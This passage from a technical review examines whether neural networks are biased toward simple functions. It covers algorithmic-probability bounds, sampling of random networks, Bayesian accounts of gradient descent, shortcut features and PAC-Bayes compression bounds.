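This objection is stronger against a universal match than against the claim that data are compressible. In Goldblum and colleagues' experiments, networks compressed the labels of most tabular datasets, though tree-based methods might have compressed them further. Batterman and Woodward do not measure program length, and a function that looks complicated when written as correlations among many pixels may still have a short program.

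### How people make and choose datasets

In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) doubt that "the world is simple" explains much. The success of machine learning might be evidence that the world is simple, but that success is what the simplicity was supposed to explain. They also raise the possibility, without endorsing it, that part of the simplicity comes from the people who make the data. Researchers decide what to record, sort it into categories and standardize the format, which may leave simple patterns for a learner to find.

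A network can find patterns that nobody put in by hand. An image classifier, for example, receives raw colour values and finds its own features. But the makers of an image dataset choose the categories and can leave out unclear pictures. Batterman and Woodward observe that few training images fall between cat and dog, which makes the classes easier to separate. They treat this as a fact about natural images, though curation could produce the same effect. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that the simplicity may come partly from the world and that the human contribution varies by domain. That contribution is small for internet text, which collectors do little more than label as language. Their proposal is so far only a sketch, but it could be tested by comparing how well labels compress before and after curation.

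Benchmark datasets also tend to be selected for learnability. People usually collect labels that they expect the inputs to predict, and a dataset on which every method fails is unlikely to become a benchmark. MNIST, CIFAR-10 and many of the OpenML tables had probably been selected in this way before anyone measured their complexity. Their labels would compress well even if most questions about the world had answers that no short program could produce.

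This selection matters little for the practical question of whether one kind of model can serve many purposes, because that question concerns only the problems people want to solve. It does weaken the broader claim of Goldblum and colleagues that real-world problems "disproportionately generate low-complexity data". They concede that they cannot be sure their observations hold for all datasets. Because networks are now a standard tool, researchers may also keep the tasks that suit networks and drop the others, which would create a match between tasks and networks even if nature had no general tendency toward short programs.

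## Why would random weights produce simple functions?

Compressible data would explain little unless networks also favoured functions with short descriptions. An argument from algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of program length, suggests that networks with randomly drawn weights do favour such functions, though one might expect them to produce random-looking ones. Two theorems about particular kinds of network, neither stated in terms of programs, also suggest a bias toward simple functions.

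### Frequent outputs have short descriptions

Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that a general-purpose computer fed with coin flips, as in the definition of the Solomonoff prior, prints x with a probability between 2^(−K(x)) and a constant multiple of that number. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) extends a version of the upper limit to much weaker systems. It considers any map, meaning a fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs. For a neural network, this is the parameter-function map, with each function written as a string.

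Suppose that one input in a thousand produces the output x. A program can run the map on every input, record how often each output occurs, and give the frequent ones short codewords, much as arithmetic coding does with probable labels. The codeword for x then takes about 1 + log₂ 1000, or 11 bits. Anyone who has the map can recover x from those 11 bits and a decoding program whose length does not depend on x. (For a real network the program would take absurdly long to run, but K counts only length.) In general,

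K(x|g,n) ≤ log₂(1/P(x)) + c,

where g is the map, n is the length of its inputs and c is a constant. Rearranged, this says

P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x|g,n)+c).

So no output can be both frequent and hard to describe for someone who knows the map.

Two more steps make the bound usable. If the map itself has a short description, knowing it hardly helps to describe a complex x, so K(x|g,n) is close to K(x). And since nobody can compute K, Dingle and colleagues put a proxy K̃ in its place, usually Lempel-Ziv complexity:

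P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x)+b).

The constants a and b depend on the map but not on x. By default, b is 0 and a is log₂ N divided by the highest complexity score, where N is the number of possible outputs. With these values, the bound falls to 1/N at the most complex output. Dingle and colleagues offer this last form as a working assumption, not a theorem. They tested it on systems ranging from RNA folding to a model of financial trading, and it described the most frequent outputs well on a logarithmic scale.

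They list five conditions:

1. The map has a short description compared with its typical outputs.
2. There are far more inputs than outputs, so that probabilities can differ.
3. There are many possible outputs.
4. The map is nonlinear, because linear maps cannot favour any output.
5. The map does not mainly produce pseudorandom strings, which have short programs but high proxy scores.

Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet all five conditions. A description of the map has to specify the architecture and how to evaluate it on every input, and its length grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs to the network. A typical Boolean function of n inputs takes 2^n bits to describe, which is far more when n is large. But the small network in their main experiment has only seven inputs, and 2^7 bits is just 16 characters of program text. That is too short to describe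 a two-layer network in an ordinary programming language, so strictly speaking, the derivation guarantees nothing about this network. Dingle and colleagues conjecture that the relation holds well outside the range where they can prove it.

One of their examples shows why the first condition matters. They multiplied 32-bit inputs by a fixed matrix of random +1s and −1s and recorded only the sign of each result, which is roughly what one layer of a network does once its weights are fixed. More than half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1 percent of the outputs, but an output's probability was unrelated to its complexity. The matrix's 1,024 random bits determined which outputs were frequent. When each row was a shifted copy of the row above, a simplicity bias appeared, but only if the first row was simple. The parameter-function map doesn't have this problem because the random weights are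 its input, not part of its description.

### An upper bound does not prove a bias

A map that gives each of the 2^128 Boolean functions with seven inputs the same probability, 2^(−128), has no bias but still satisfies the bound. The bound equals 2^(−128) for the most complex function and is higher for all the others. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the arguments "do not prove that maps are biased". A member of the Oxford group repeats the caveat in a blog post, *Deep Neural Networks are biased, at initialisation, towards simple functions*.

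When its conditions hold, the argument rules out a network that is strongly biased toward a few patternless functions. Any strong bias must be toward functions with short descriptions, but the argument doesn't explain why such a bias would exist.

A simple map can lack a simplicity bias. The logistic map repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with μx(1−x). The resulting series becomes a binary string if we write 1 for every value of at least one half and 0 for the rest. The rule is short, but Hamzi and Dingle (2024), in *Simplicity bias, algorithmic probability, and the random logistic map*, note that the strings show no simplicity bias when μ is close to 4. According to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (2024), nobody has yet determined which systems have the bias.

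### Simple outputs that rarely appear

Levin's theorem guarantees that every simple output is reasonably probable, but the bound for weaker maps sets no such lower limit. Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, report simple but improbable outputs in essentially every map studied up to then, including those of neural networks. On a plot of probability against complexity, the outputs fill a triangle under the bound instead of lying along it. Simple, improbable outputs also occur in small maps for which researchers ran every possible input, so more sampling would not remove them. Patterns missed by the complexity proxy don't explain them either, because that error would overstate the complexity of simple outputs and push them above the bound.

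One of their examples uses economic time series from the World Bank, with each value marked 1 if it lies above the average of its series and 0 if below. A run of zeros followed by a run of ones was about a thousand times as frequent as a row of ones with a single zero in the middle, although the two strings had the same low complexity score. Any steadily growing quantity produces the first string. The second requires one very low value among high ones, which is rare in economic data.

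Alaskandarani and Dingle also tested how well complexity alone predicts which of two outputs is more probable. Their most thoroughly sampled map was a finite-state transducer, a very limited kind of computer. Guessing that the simpler output was more probable was right 79 percent of the time when the pairs were generated from random inputs. It was right 63 percent of the time when the pairs were drawn from a list of all outputs, with each output equally likely to be picked. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

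*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2020) showed that simple outputs with probabilities far below the bound have little total probability. One can specify any input by giving its output x and its position in the list of all inputs that produce x. If x is simple and the list is short, every input on the list has a short description. More precisely, if P(x) is lower than the bound by a factor of 2^Δ, each of these inputs can be compressed by about Δ bits. By the counting argument for strings, at most a fraction 2^(1−Δ) of all inputs can be compressed that much. So, up to a constant factor, at most one random draw in 500 gives an output whose probability is a thousand times lower than the bound. The seven-input network roughly followed this rule.

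This result isn't evidence of bias either, because nearly all outputs of an unbiased map are complex and lie close to the bound too. It also doesn't guarantee that any particular function is likely. One with a very short program may still be so improbable that a randomly initialized network will almost never compute it.

### Sampling a small network

The evidence that networks are in fact biased comes from sampling. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew the weights of their seven-input network up to ten billion times. The activation function was ReLU, which passes on positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. When they ranked the functions by frequency, the one at rank r had a probability of about

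P(r) = 1/(r ln 2^128) = 1/(88.7 r).

This is a form of Zipf's law. The formula has no adjustable constants and depends only on a function's rank and the total number of functions. It gives the top-ranked function a probability of 1.1 percent, compared with 2^(−128), or about 3 × 10^(−39), under uniform choice. The last function gets about 3 × 10^(−41). The top-ranked function is therefore 2^128 times as likely as the last, hence the estimate of 39 orders of magnitude. The sample can test the formula only down to about rank 100 million.

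Even with this strong bias, rare functions together hold most of the probability. Under the formula, every doubling of the rank adds 1/128 of the total probability. The first million functions together get about 16 percent, and roughly three quarters of all draws produce a function rarer than the ten-billionth most frequent. A prior proportional to 2^(−K) would spread its probability in a similar way, but the evidence linking the bias to simplicity is the low Lempel-Ziv scores of the frequent functions, not the shape of the curve.

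The curve hardly changed when Valle Pérez and colleagues drew the weights from a uniform distribution instead of a normal one, or varied the spread, though it changed more in networks with the tanh activation function. Depth had more effect. Networks with two hidden layers produced more high-complexity functions than those with none, probably because they can compute more functions. Adding more layers shifted the distribution back toward low complexity.

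### Sampling labels for photographs

Counting becomes impossible with larger inputs. A thousand photographs have 2^1000 possible two-class labelings, or about 10^301, so random draws would almost never repeat one unless it was very probable. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore drew the weights of a four-layer convolutional network only 250 times and calculated the probability of each resulting labeling of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They relied on a known result that the outputs of an infinitely wide random network follow a Gaussian process, meaning that the outputs on any set of images have a joint bell-curve distribution. They measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, the share of images that have a differently labeled input close by. The more probable labelings had markedly lower ratios.

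The calculated probabilities are approximate. On sets of 1,000 inputs, the logarithms of the probabilities from two methods differed by up to about 10 percent, which is ten orders of magnitude for a probability of 10^(−100). In a separate check on ten MNIST digits, where counting is feasible, the Gaussian process agreed closely with the observed frequencies of a fully connected network.

A harder problem in interpreting the correlation is that the experiment does not measure program length. A Gaussian process of this kind gives similar images similar outputs, so a labeling that often separates close neighbours is improbable almost by construction. The experiment is good evidence that random convolutional networks favour labelings that are insensitive to small changes, but such a labeling need not have a short program.

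The blog post describes a case between these two extremes, in which a fully connected network sorted 100 MNIST images into two classes. In ten million random draws of the weights, the probability of a single labeling went as high as 5 percent. If all labelings were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 10^(−30).

### A preference for unbalanced outputs

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved that a bias exists in at least one case, in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*. They studied the perceptron, a single unit that multiplies n binary inputs by weights and returns 1 if the sum is above zero. Let T be the number of the 2^n possible inputs for which it returns 1. If each weight is as likely to be positive as negative, independently of its size and of the other signs, then

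P(T = t) = 2^(−n) for every t from 0 to 2^n − 1.

With two inputs, one can check this by hand. If both weights are negative, the unit never returns 1. If both are positive, it returns 1 for three of the four inputs. If the signs differ, the larger weight decides the answer for the input 11, which gives either one or two 1s. Each of the four sign combinations has probability 1/4. If the two weights also come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the larger, and the functions have these probabilities:

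| Number of 1s | Functions | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | always 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 only for input 01; 1 only for input 10 | 1/8 |
| 2 | copy the first input; copy the second input | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1 if either input is 1 | 1/4 |

The general proof works the same way. For any fixed sizes of the weights, the 2^n sign combinations are equally likely, and each gives a different value of T.

The bias arises because far fewer functions have extreme values of T than moderate ones. With seven inputs, the perceptron returns 1 for at most 12 of the 128 possible inputs about one time in ten. A function chosen uniformly from all 2^128 does so with probability below 10^-21. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues call unbalanced functions low in entropy and show that they also have short logical formulas. For example, one can write a function of seven inputs that returns 1 in only three cases by describing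 those cases, which takes fewer than 42 logical connectives.

A perceptron can compute only a tiny fraction of all Boolean functions, so the result for deeper networks matters more. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, and with suitable threshold terms (constants that each unit adds to its sum), adding a ReLU layer never raises the average entropy. With very many layers, the network almost always computes one of the two constant functions, which are as simple as possible but useless for classification.

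The preference also depends on how the inputs are written. If a perceptron without a threshold term receives −1 in place of 0, it returns opposite outputs for opposite inputs, so it returns 1 for exactly half of them. This removes the bias toward unbalanced functions, even though the programs for these functions are not appreciably longer. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues regard this case as an isolated exception, and adding layers quickly restores the bias.

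### A preference for insensitive functions

The other theorem concerns wide, deep ReLU networks with n binary inputs. In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd asked how many bits of an input one must flip to change the network's answer. If one picks the bits as cleverly as possible, the average number for large n is at least

√(n / (2π ln n)).

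If one flips input bits at random, the average number of flips needed to change the network's output grows in proportion to n, the number of input bits. For 1,000 input bits, the formula gives an average of nearly five flips when the bits are well chosen. In simulations of networks with two hidden layers, random flipping took about n/3 flips, or roughly 330. A function chosen uniformly from all possible ones needs, on average, one well-chosen flip or two random flips.

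The reason is that each input bit contributes only a little to the final sum. With 1,000 inputs, one flip changes the sum by at most about 6 percent of its typical size, and random flips partly cancel one another. After h flips the change has grown only to about 2√(h/n) of the typical size, so it takes around n/4 flips to reverse the sign and with it the answer. (With tanh in place of ReLU, the distance to the nearest different answer can be much shorter.)

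De Palma and colleagues conclude that the probability of a network with random weights computing parity is exponentially small in n. The general bound allows for simple but improbable outputs, and their theorem identifies parity as one.

### How much do the two theorems explain?

Since the flip theorem holds only for large n, it can't account for the seven-input experiment. For n = 7 its formula gives a distance below one, which every function satisfies. The preference for unbalanced outputs, on the other hand, could account for a good deal. Imagine a rule that first draws the number of 1s uniformly from 0 to 128 and then places them at random among the 128 outputs. This rule has no other preference, yet its probabilities come close to the Zipf formula at the end of each group:

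| Outputs that differ from the majority | Number of functions | Probability of each under the rule | Zipf formula at the last rank in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 7.8 × 10^(−3) | 5.6 × 10^(−3) |
| 1 | 256 | 6.1 × 10^(−5) | 4.4 × 10^(−5) |
| 2 | 16,256 | 9.5 × 10^(−7) | 6.8 × 10^(−7) |
| 3 | 682,752 | 2.3 × 10^(−8) | 1.6 × 10^(−8) |

The rule's probabilities span 37 orders of magnitude, nearly as many as the estimate for the network, and its most frequent functions would also have low Lempel-Ziv scores. So a wide spread of probabilities and a link with Lempel-Ziv complexity are not enough to show a bias toward short programs. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues themselves suggest that the bias toward unbalanced outputs may largely determine the perceptron's rank curve.

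It can't be the whole explanation, because the imaginary rule gives every function with 64 ones the same probability, about 3 × 10^(−40). Real perceptrons favor some of these functions over others, and the seven most frequent were those that copy a single input. These functions have very short programs, but they are also insensitive, since only one of the seven possible input flips changes the answer. The preference among functions with the same number of ones was weaker when the weights came from a uniform distribution instead of a bell curve.

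Neither property guarantees low Kolmogorov complexity. For example, a function of 1,000 bits that returns 1 only for a billion randomly chosen inputs is extremely unbalanced, and changing its output from almost any input takes hundreds of bit flips. But its shortest program has to identify those billion inputs, which takes nearly a trillion bits. That is tiny compared with the 2^1000 bits a typical function needs, but far too much to learn from any realistic training set.

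An experiment would have to hold both balance and sensitivity fixed to show a preference for short programs themselves. Valle Pérez and colleagues held only balance fixed, by training a small network on target functions with equally many 0s and 1s. The network's errors still rose with the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the target, but they also rose with a measure based on sensitivity, so we can't tell from this result which of the two matters.

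## Does the preference survive training and improve test accuracy?

The 2018 experiments used random sampling, which describes untrained networks. The bias of these networks matters in practice only if gradient descent finds the same kind of function and such functions do well on new examples. Bayes' rule connects these two conditions.

### From prior to posterior

Let S be a training set of m labelled examples. The posterior P(f|S) is the probability of the function f given S:

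P(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S).

If we keep only the functions that label every training example correctly, P(S|f) is 1 for those functions and 0 for all others. P(S) does not depend on f, so the posterior ranks the remaining functions in the same order as the prior.

P(S) is the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set. The higher it is, the better the network's bias suits the task. In the form that Mingard and colleagues use, a PAC-Bayes bound guarantees a test error of at most roughly −ln P(S)/m, where m is the number of training examples. If one random network in a million fits a set of 64 examples, the bound is about 22 percent. If all functions are equally likely, P(S) is 2^(−64) and the bound is 69 percent, which is worse than guessing.

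### Weakening the bias on purpose

A network can be biased toward simple functions and generalize well for some unrelated reason. To test whether the bias is responsible, one has to change it and see whether test accuracy changes too. Mingard and colleagues did this with ten-layer tanh networks, 40 units wide, in which the bias weakens as the weights' initial spread, σ_w, increases. They varied σ_w from 1 to 8 and estimated the prior for each value from 100 million random draws.

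They then chose target functions of different Lempel-Ziv complexity on seven binary inputs. For each target, they trained networks with σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 on 64 of the 128 input patterns, from 1,000 starting points, and stopped each run when the network made no training errors.

On simple targets, the σ_w = 8 network made many more test errors than the σ_w = 1 network. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both networks did poorly on very complex targets. The function that training found most often with σ_w = 1 was typically simpler than the target, while the functions it found with σ_w = 8 were typically more complex.

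### Why a large preference can still be too small

Because about 2^K functions have complexity K, only a prior proportional to 2^(−K) gives every level of complexity the same share. If the prior is instead proportional to 2^(−αK), the share of level K is proportional to

2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

At α = 0.9, where the bias looks nearly the same, a hundred extra bits multiply the share by about a thousand. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution over Lempel-Ziv scores at σ_w = 1, but at σ_w = 8 almost all the draws were complex.

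The σ_w = 8 network can make its simplest functions 10^25 times as probable as the average function and still generalize badly, because the average probability is only 2^(−128). Each of these simplest functions therefore has a probability of about 3 × 10^(−14), or about once in 30 trillion random draws. The σ_w = 1 network has a prior like that of a ReLU network, whose most probable function comes up about once in 90 draws.

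Training data remove most of the competitors, but a rough calculation shows why 64 examples are too few. About 1.8 × 10^19 functions still fit them. If the target's competitors have average prior probability, the target gets most of the posterior only when it is more than 1.8 × 10^19 times as probable as the average. The very simplest targets pass this threshold at σ_w = 8, but a target a million times less probable than they are already fails. At σ_w = 1 the advantage starts at around 10^36, which leaves room for much more complex targets. (Real competitors are harder to beat than average ones, since functions that nearly match a simple target tend to be fairly simple themselves.)

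Another test supports this explanation. Mingard and colleagues discarded every learned function above a complexity limit, then raised the limit. Once the limit exceeded the target's complexity, error grew in proportion to the limit for a learner that picked randomly among functions that fit the training data. The σ_w = 1 network's error hardly changed, because training seldom produced the complex functions that the higher limit allowed.

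### Predicting the result of training

The Bayesian account also predicts how complex the learned functions will be. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. At ε = 0.1 and m = 64 that is about one in 850. Mingard and colleagues grouped the functions by complexity and multiplied two factors:

P(K|S) ∝ P(K) · (1 − ε(K))^m.

P(K) comes from random draws of the network's weights and doesn't depend on the target. The second factor, which doesn't depend on the network, is the probability of fitting the training examples, averaged over the five functions closest to the target at each complexity level. Neither factor uses gradient descent, yet their product reproduced the main features of the distributions found by training, for three targets, several training set sizes, and both values of σ_w. Using one function or fifty instead of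 five made little difference.

The match is limited evidence about Kolmogorov complexity. It concerns only the distribution of Lempel-Ziv scores, so training could favour some functions over others with the same score without affecting the match. Besides changing complexity, a larger σ_w pushes a tanh network into a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so random functions also become more sensitive to single input flips. The experiment shows that a prior with a weaker bias generalizes worse on simple targets, but it doesn't establish whether this happens because the functions have longer descriptions or because they are more sensitive to their inputs.

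For images, Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 200-unit layers on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Test error rose with σ_w and the number of layers. For MNIST they also measured the prior, using the critical sample ratio as the complexity measure, and a larger σ_w again moved probability toward complex functions. When they corrupted 25 or 50 percent of the MNIST training labels, which makes the target more complex, the more strongly biased network's advantage shrank. They could not calculate the likelihoods for systems this large, so their argument for images relies on the resemblance to the Boolean results.

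They limit their claim to what they call the first-order question, why networks with far more weights than examples generalize at all. The second-order question is how to improve a network that is already decent. There they expect SGD to add its own biases, particularly through the features it learns, and they suggest that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from such biases. They also could not make the simplicity bias much stronger than it is at σ_w = 1, so they have not tested whether too strong a bias is harmful too.

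### Does gradient descent sample from this posterior?

Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis compared the two distributions in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021). They reported that SGD finds each function roughly as often as the Bayesian posterior predicts, across many datasets and architectures. Peleg and Hein, in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), do not accept the 2021 calculation as evidence about practical networks, because it relies on an approximation for infinitely wide ones.

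Direct sampling avoids the approximation. In *Loss landscapes are all you need* (2023), Ping-yeh Chiang, Goldblum and colleagues drew weights at random until a setting fit the training set, a procedure they called Guess and Check. They concluded that the resulting networks generalize about as well as trained ones, and that SGD's own bias is only a secondary effect. The idea behind this is the volume hypothesis, which holds that among all weight settings that fit the data, those that generalize well take up far more volume than those that don't.

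Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with LeNet, a small convolutional network, on 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. For each way of choosing the initial weights they collected 2,000 fitting networks by each method. With Chiang's choice, weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the two methods came out almost equal:

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random draws | 82.8% |
| SGD, weights drawn between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
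| SGD, standard initialization | 96.3% |

Weights drawn between −1 and 1 are so large that the network's outputs are extreme from the start. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, the gradients nearly vanish and training stops almost at once, often with examples still close to the boundary between the classes. Standard initialization scales the weights down to suit each layer's size, and SGD then continues to improve the network past that point.

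This result counts against the view that the prior alone determines test accuracy. In a ReLU network like this one, multiplying all the weights of a layer by the same positive number changes the size of the outputs but not which class has the largest one. All the uniform initializations that Peleg and Hein tried therefore give exactly the same prior over classifiers, and random draws did about equally well with each. SGD's accuracy still differed by almost 13 percentage points between initializations, which the prior cannot explain because it was the same for both.

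It does explain much of the rest. Guessing would be right half the time, and random networks that fit the training data achieve about 70 percent of the improvement over guessing that well-trained networks achieve. But their test error is 17.2 percent, more than four times the 3.7 percent of networks trained with SGD. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by random search that already fit the training data, and further training improved the test accuracy of almost all of them.

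Researchers also disagree about the effect of network size. Chiang and colleagues reported that random networks that fit the training data improve with width. They compared networks at equal loss after dividing each network's outputs by a measure of the size of its weights. Peleg and Hein argue that this is misleading when the networks differ in width. When they instead divided by how steeply the output changes with the input, the trend reversed. Average accuracy, which needs no such correction, stayed roughly flat as random networks grew wider but rose for networks trained with SGD. Extra depth lowered the accuracy of random networks and either lowered or did not change that of trained ones. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture.

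Their comparisons of network size used training sets of at most 32 images, and they acknowledge that deeper networks can generalize well with enough data. A function chosen at random fits 32 two-class labels about once in four billion attempts, and the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of images. Nobody can run this comparison at the scale of ordinary training, so at that scale the question has to be studied theoretically.

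### A case in which random search fails

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that gradient descent is sometimes necessary. Their task is to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few weighted sums of its entries. The table has low rank, which means its rows are combinations of a few basic rows. Their experiments used a five-by-five table of rank one, so every row was a multiple of a single row. Specifying such a table takes nine numbers, while an arbitrary one takes 25. The learner received 15 sums, which is too few to determine an arbitrary table but can be enough for a learner that favours low rank.

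The model builds the table by multiplying several weight matrices, with or without an activation function between them. Alexander and colleagues proved that with no activation function, or with one such as tanh, random search gets worse as the matrices grow wider. In the limit of infinite width, a network that fits the data is no more likely to predict the rest of the table correctly than one drawn without regard to the data. Gradient descent provably succeeds in at least one such case, with two matrices and no activation function.

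This happens because the entries of a very wide random product behave like independent draws from a bell curve, so knowing some combinations of them reveals nothing about the others. The theorem assumes a fixed tolerance for training error and has unspecified constants, but random search did fall to chance level in the experiments as the width increased.

A rank-one table has a short description, but the prior of a wide network of this kind does not favor it. Each column of the table is formally the network's output for a separate input, and these inputs have nothing in common. Photographs of digits overlap, so even a very wide random network tends to give similar photographs the same label. That is probably why the random networks of Peleg and Hein stayed well above chance at every width. Their bias can use similarity between inputs, but it may not favor a function whose short description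 does not show up as such similarity.

Depth had the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues proved that, in suitably normalized networks without an activation function, random search approaches perfect accuracy on rank-one tables as layers are added, because a product of many random matrices is close to rank one. Peleg and Hein had found that depth hurts. Both results can hold if depth changes which functions a random network favours. Depth would then help only when the target is one of those functions.

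### Guarantees for random fitting networks

If a small network can already do the task, random search in a large one can succeed for a reason unrelated to similarity. Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved a version of this in 2024 for networks with a limited set of weight values. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extended it to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights.

Suppose a network of width w and depth d computes the target function. We can copy it into part of a larger network of width W and depth D and give the unused units strongly negative thresholds, so that ReLU sets their outputs to zero. The weights leading out of these units then have no effect and can take any value. The copied weights can also vary a little without changing the output much. One small network therefore corresponds to a large volume of parameter settings in the larger network, all of which compute nearly the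 same function.

Settings that generalize badly lose ground as data accumulate. A network that errs on a fraction t of inputs fits n random examples with probability at most e^(−tn). Once n is large enough, the bad settings that still fit occupy much less volume than the copies of the small network. Madhow and Wang conclude that a random fitting network has, with high probability, a test error of at most about

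w·d·W·D / n,

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. For a target that needs width 10 and depth 3, in a network of width 1,000 and depth 10, the numerator is 300,000. The large network has about nine million weights, so the guarantee depends more on the size of the solution than on the size of the model. It still weakens in proportion to W. With a fixed number of examples it becomes empty as the network widens, which leaves room for failures like those that Alexander and colleagues found.

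The guarantee also allows for a small fraction of wrong labels. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error is at least about W·ε, where W is the network's width. At width 100, 1 percent wrong labels is enough to raise the bound to about 1, which guarantees nothing. Madhow and Wang say the main limitation of their work is that nobody trains networks by this rule.

Here, a function is "simple" if a small ReLU network can compute it, which is different from having a short program or being insensitive to input changes. Parity is simple in this sense, so the guarantee applies to it even though random deep networks almost never compute it. A prior that favours the target reduces the number of examples needed, but enough data can overcome even a very unfavourable one.

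### When a simple but misleading feature wins

So far, the test examples have come from the same source as the training examples. When they come from a different source, a preference for simplicity can lower test accuracy. In a standard example, a network has to tell water birds from land birds, and most water birds in the training photographs appear in front of water. Recognizing water is easier than recognizing birds, but a network that relies on the water will misclassify a duck in a field.

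Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when this happens by treating the learner as a compressor that sends a description of its model and then the labels encoded with that model. For N examples, the expected total length is

L(p) + N · ℓ(p),

where L(p) is the length of the model p in bits and ℓ(p) is the average number of bits per label. Under a prior of 2^(−L(p)), the model with the shortest total is also the one with the highest posterior probability, so this is the Bayesian trade-off again, with room for imperfect predictions. A complex model replaces a simple one when the bits it saves on labels exceed its extra length, at

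N = (L_complex − L_simple) / (ℓ_simple − ℓ_complex).

Marty and colleagues tested the rule on images of handwritten digits that a network had to sort into "below 5" and "5 or above". In one setting they coloured the digits so that colour alone gave the right answer 75 percent of the time, while shape always gave it. Encoding the labels using colour alone takes 0.81 bits per label. If recognizing shapes took, say, 2,000 more bits to describe than recognizing colours, the best compressor would rely on colour up to about 2,500 images and on shape after that. If colour were less reliable, the switch to shape would happen with fewer images.

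In another setting, more data did harm. Marty and colleagues flipped 15 percent of the labels, so predictions based on shape could be right at most 85 percent of the time. A combination of colour and a pattern of dots at the edge of the image predicted the flipped labels too, but a network had to memorize 100 different patterns to use it. Networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the dots once they had enough examples. The switch improved accuracy on similar images, but predictions based on the dots would fail on images with new patterns. With less data, the preference for simplicity had prevented this failure by keeping networks reliant on shape.

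Marty and colleagues tested which feature a trained network used by shuffling one feature at a time across the test images and recording how much accuracy dropped. The dataset sizes at which networks switched features correlated at 0.976 with the predicted sizes, although the networks switched gradually and the ideal compressor switches abruptly. All the networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units.

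The measure of model length limits what this agreement can show. Marty and colleagues estimated L(p) by prequential coding, the retraining scheme that Blier and Ollivier used on MNIST. They trained a network on each feature separately and added up the extra bits it needed per label before it had learned the feature. A "simple" feature is therefore one that this kind of network learns from few examples. The learning curves for separate features do predict which one wins when both are present, which is useful for anticipating shortcuts. But the test would have come out the same if networks learned some features quickly for reasons unrelated to program length.

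## Do vision and language models show the preference outside their own domain?

Goldblum and colleagues base their claim of a universal bias on experiments with models used outside the domain they were built for. They gave tables to an image network and number sequences to a trained language model. They also had a language model with random weights generate output without a prompt.

### Tables packed into images

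A convolutional network slides small filters across an image and applies the same weights at every position. This suits photographs, where neighbouring pixels tend to be related and an object looks much the same wherever it appears. Goldblum and colleagues instead gave such a network tables of data, with tasks like predicting airline delays. They turned each table row into a single-channel image. Each numerical column became one pixel, each categorical column became several pixels with only the matching one switched on, and zeros filled the rest. The network performed well even though neighbouring pixels in these images have no particular relationship.

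Goldblum and colleagues then used the length of the network's description to calculate an upper limit on its test error. The limit was close to the measured error, and they conclude that a preference for simple solutions explains almost all of the network's performance. Whether this conclusion follows depends on how the limit works and what it counts.

### How a short description limits test error

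Let h be a function chosen before seeing any data, R(h) its error on new examples, and R̂(h) its error on n independent training examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, R(h) exceeds R̂(h) by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²).

Training picks a function after seeing the data, so a guarantee has to cover every function it might return. Each function h gets a share δP(h) of the total failure probability δ, where P is a prior over the functions. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to that share gives the function's margin t. The shares add up to at most δ, so all the margins hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

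The last step is to choose the prior 2^(−K_p(h)), where K_p is Kolmogorov complexity for self-delimiting programs. The result is

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((K_p(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The length of any self-delimiting description of h can replace K_p(h), which makes the bound looser but leaves it valid.

Suppose a network has a description of 5,000 bits, including the end marker, and 20,000 training examples, and let δ be 0.01. The numerator is 3,466 + 4.6, and the square root of that sum divided by 40,000 gives a margin of 0.29. If the network gets 10 percent of its training examples wrong, its true error is at most about 39 percent, which is better than guessing between two balanced classes. The formula does not include the number of weights. Using four times as many examples, or a description a quarter as long, would halve the margin.

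### Compression built into the training

The short descriptions come from the method that Goldblum and colleagues also used to compress labels. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, write the weights of a network as

θ = θ₀ + Pw.

Here θ₀ is the random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix that defines the subspace, and w is the short list of rounded numbers that training can change. If w has d numbers, each rounded to one of L values, the description takes about d·H + L(16 + log₂ d) + 2 bits, where H is the average code length per number, at most log₂ L. With 1,000 numbers and seven values, this is at most about 3,000 bits.

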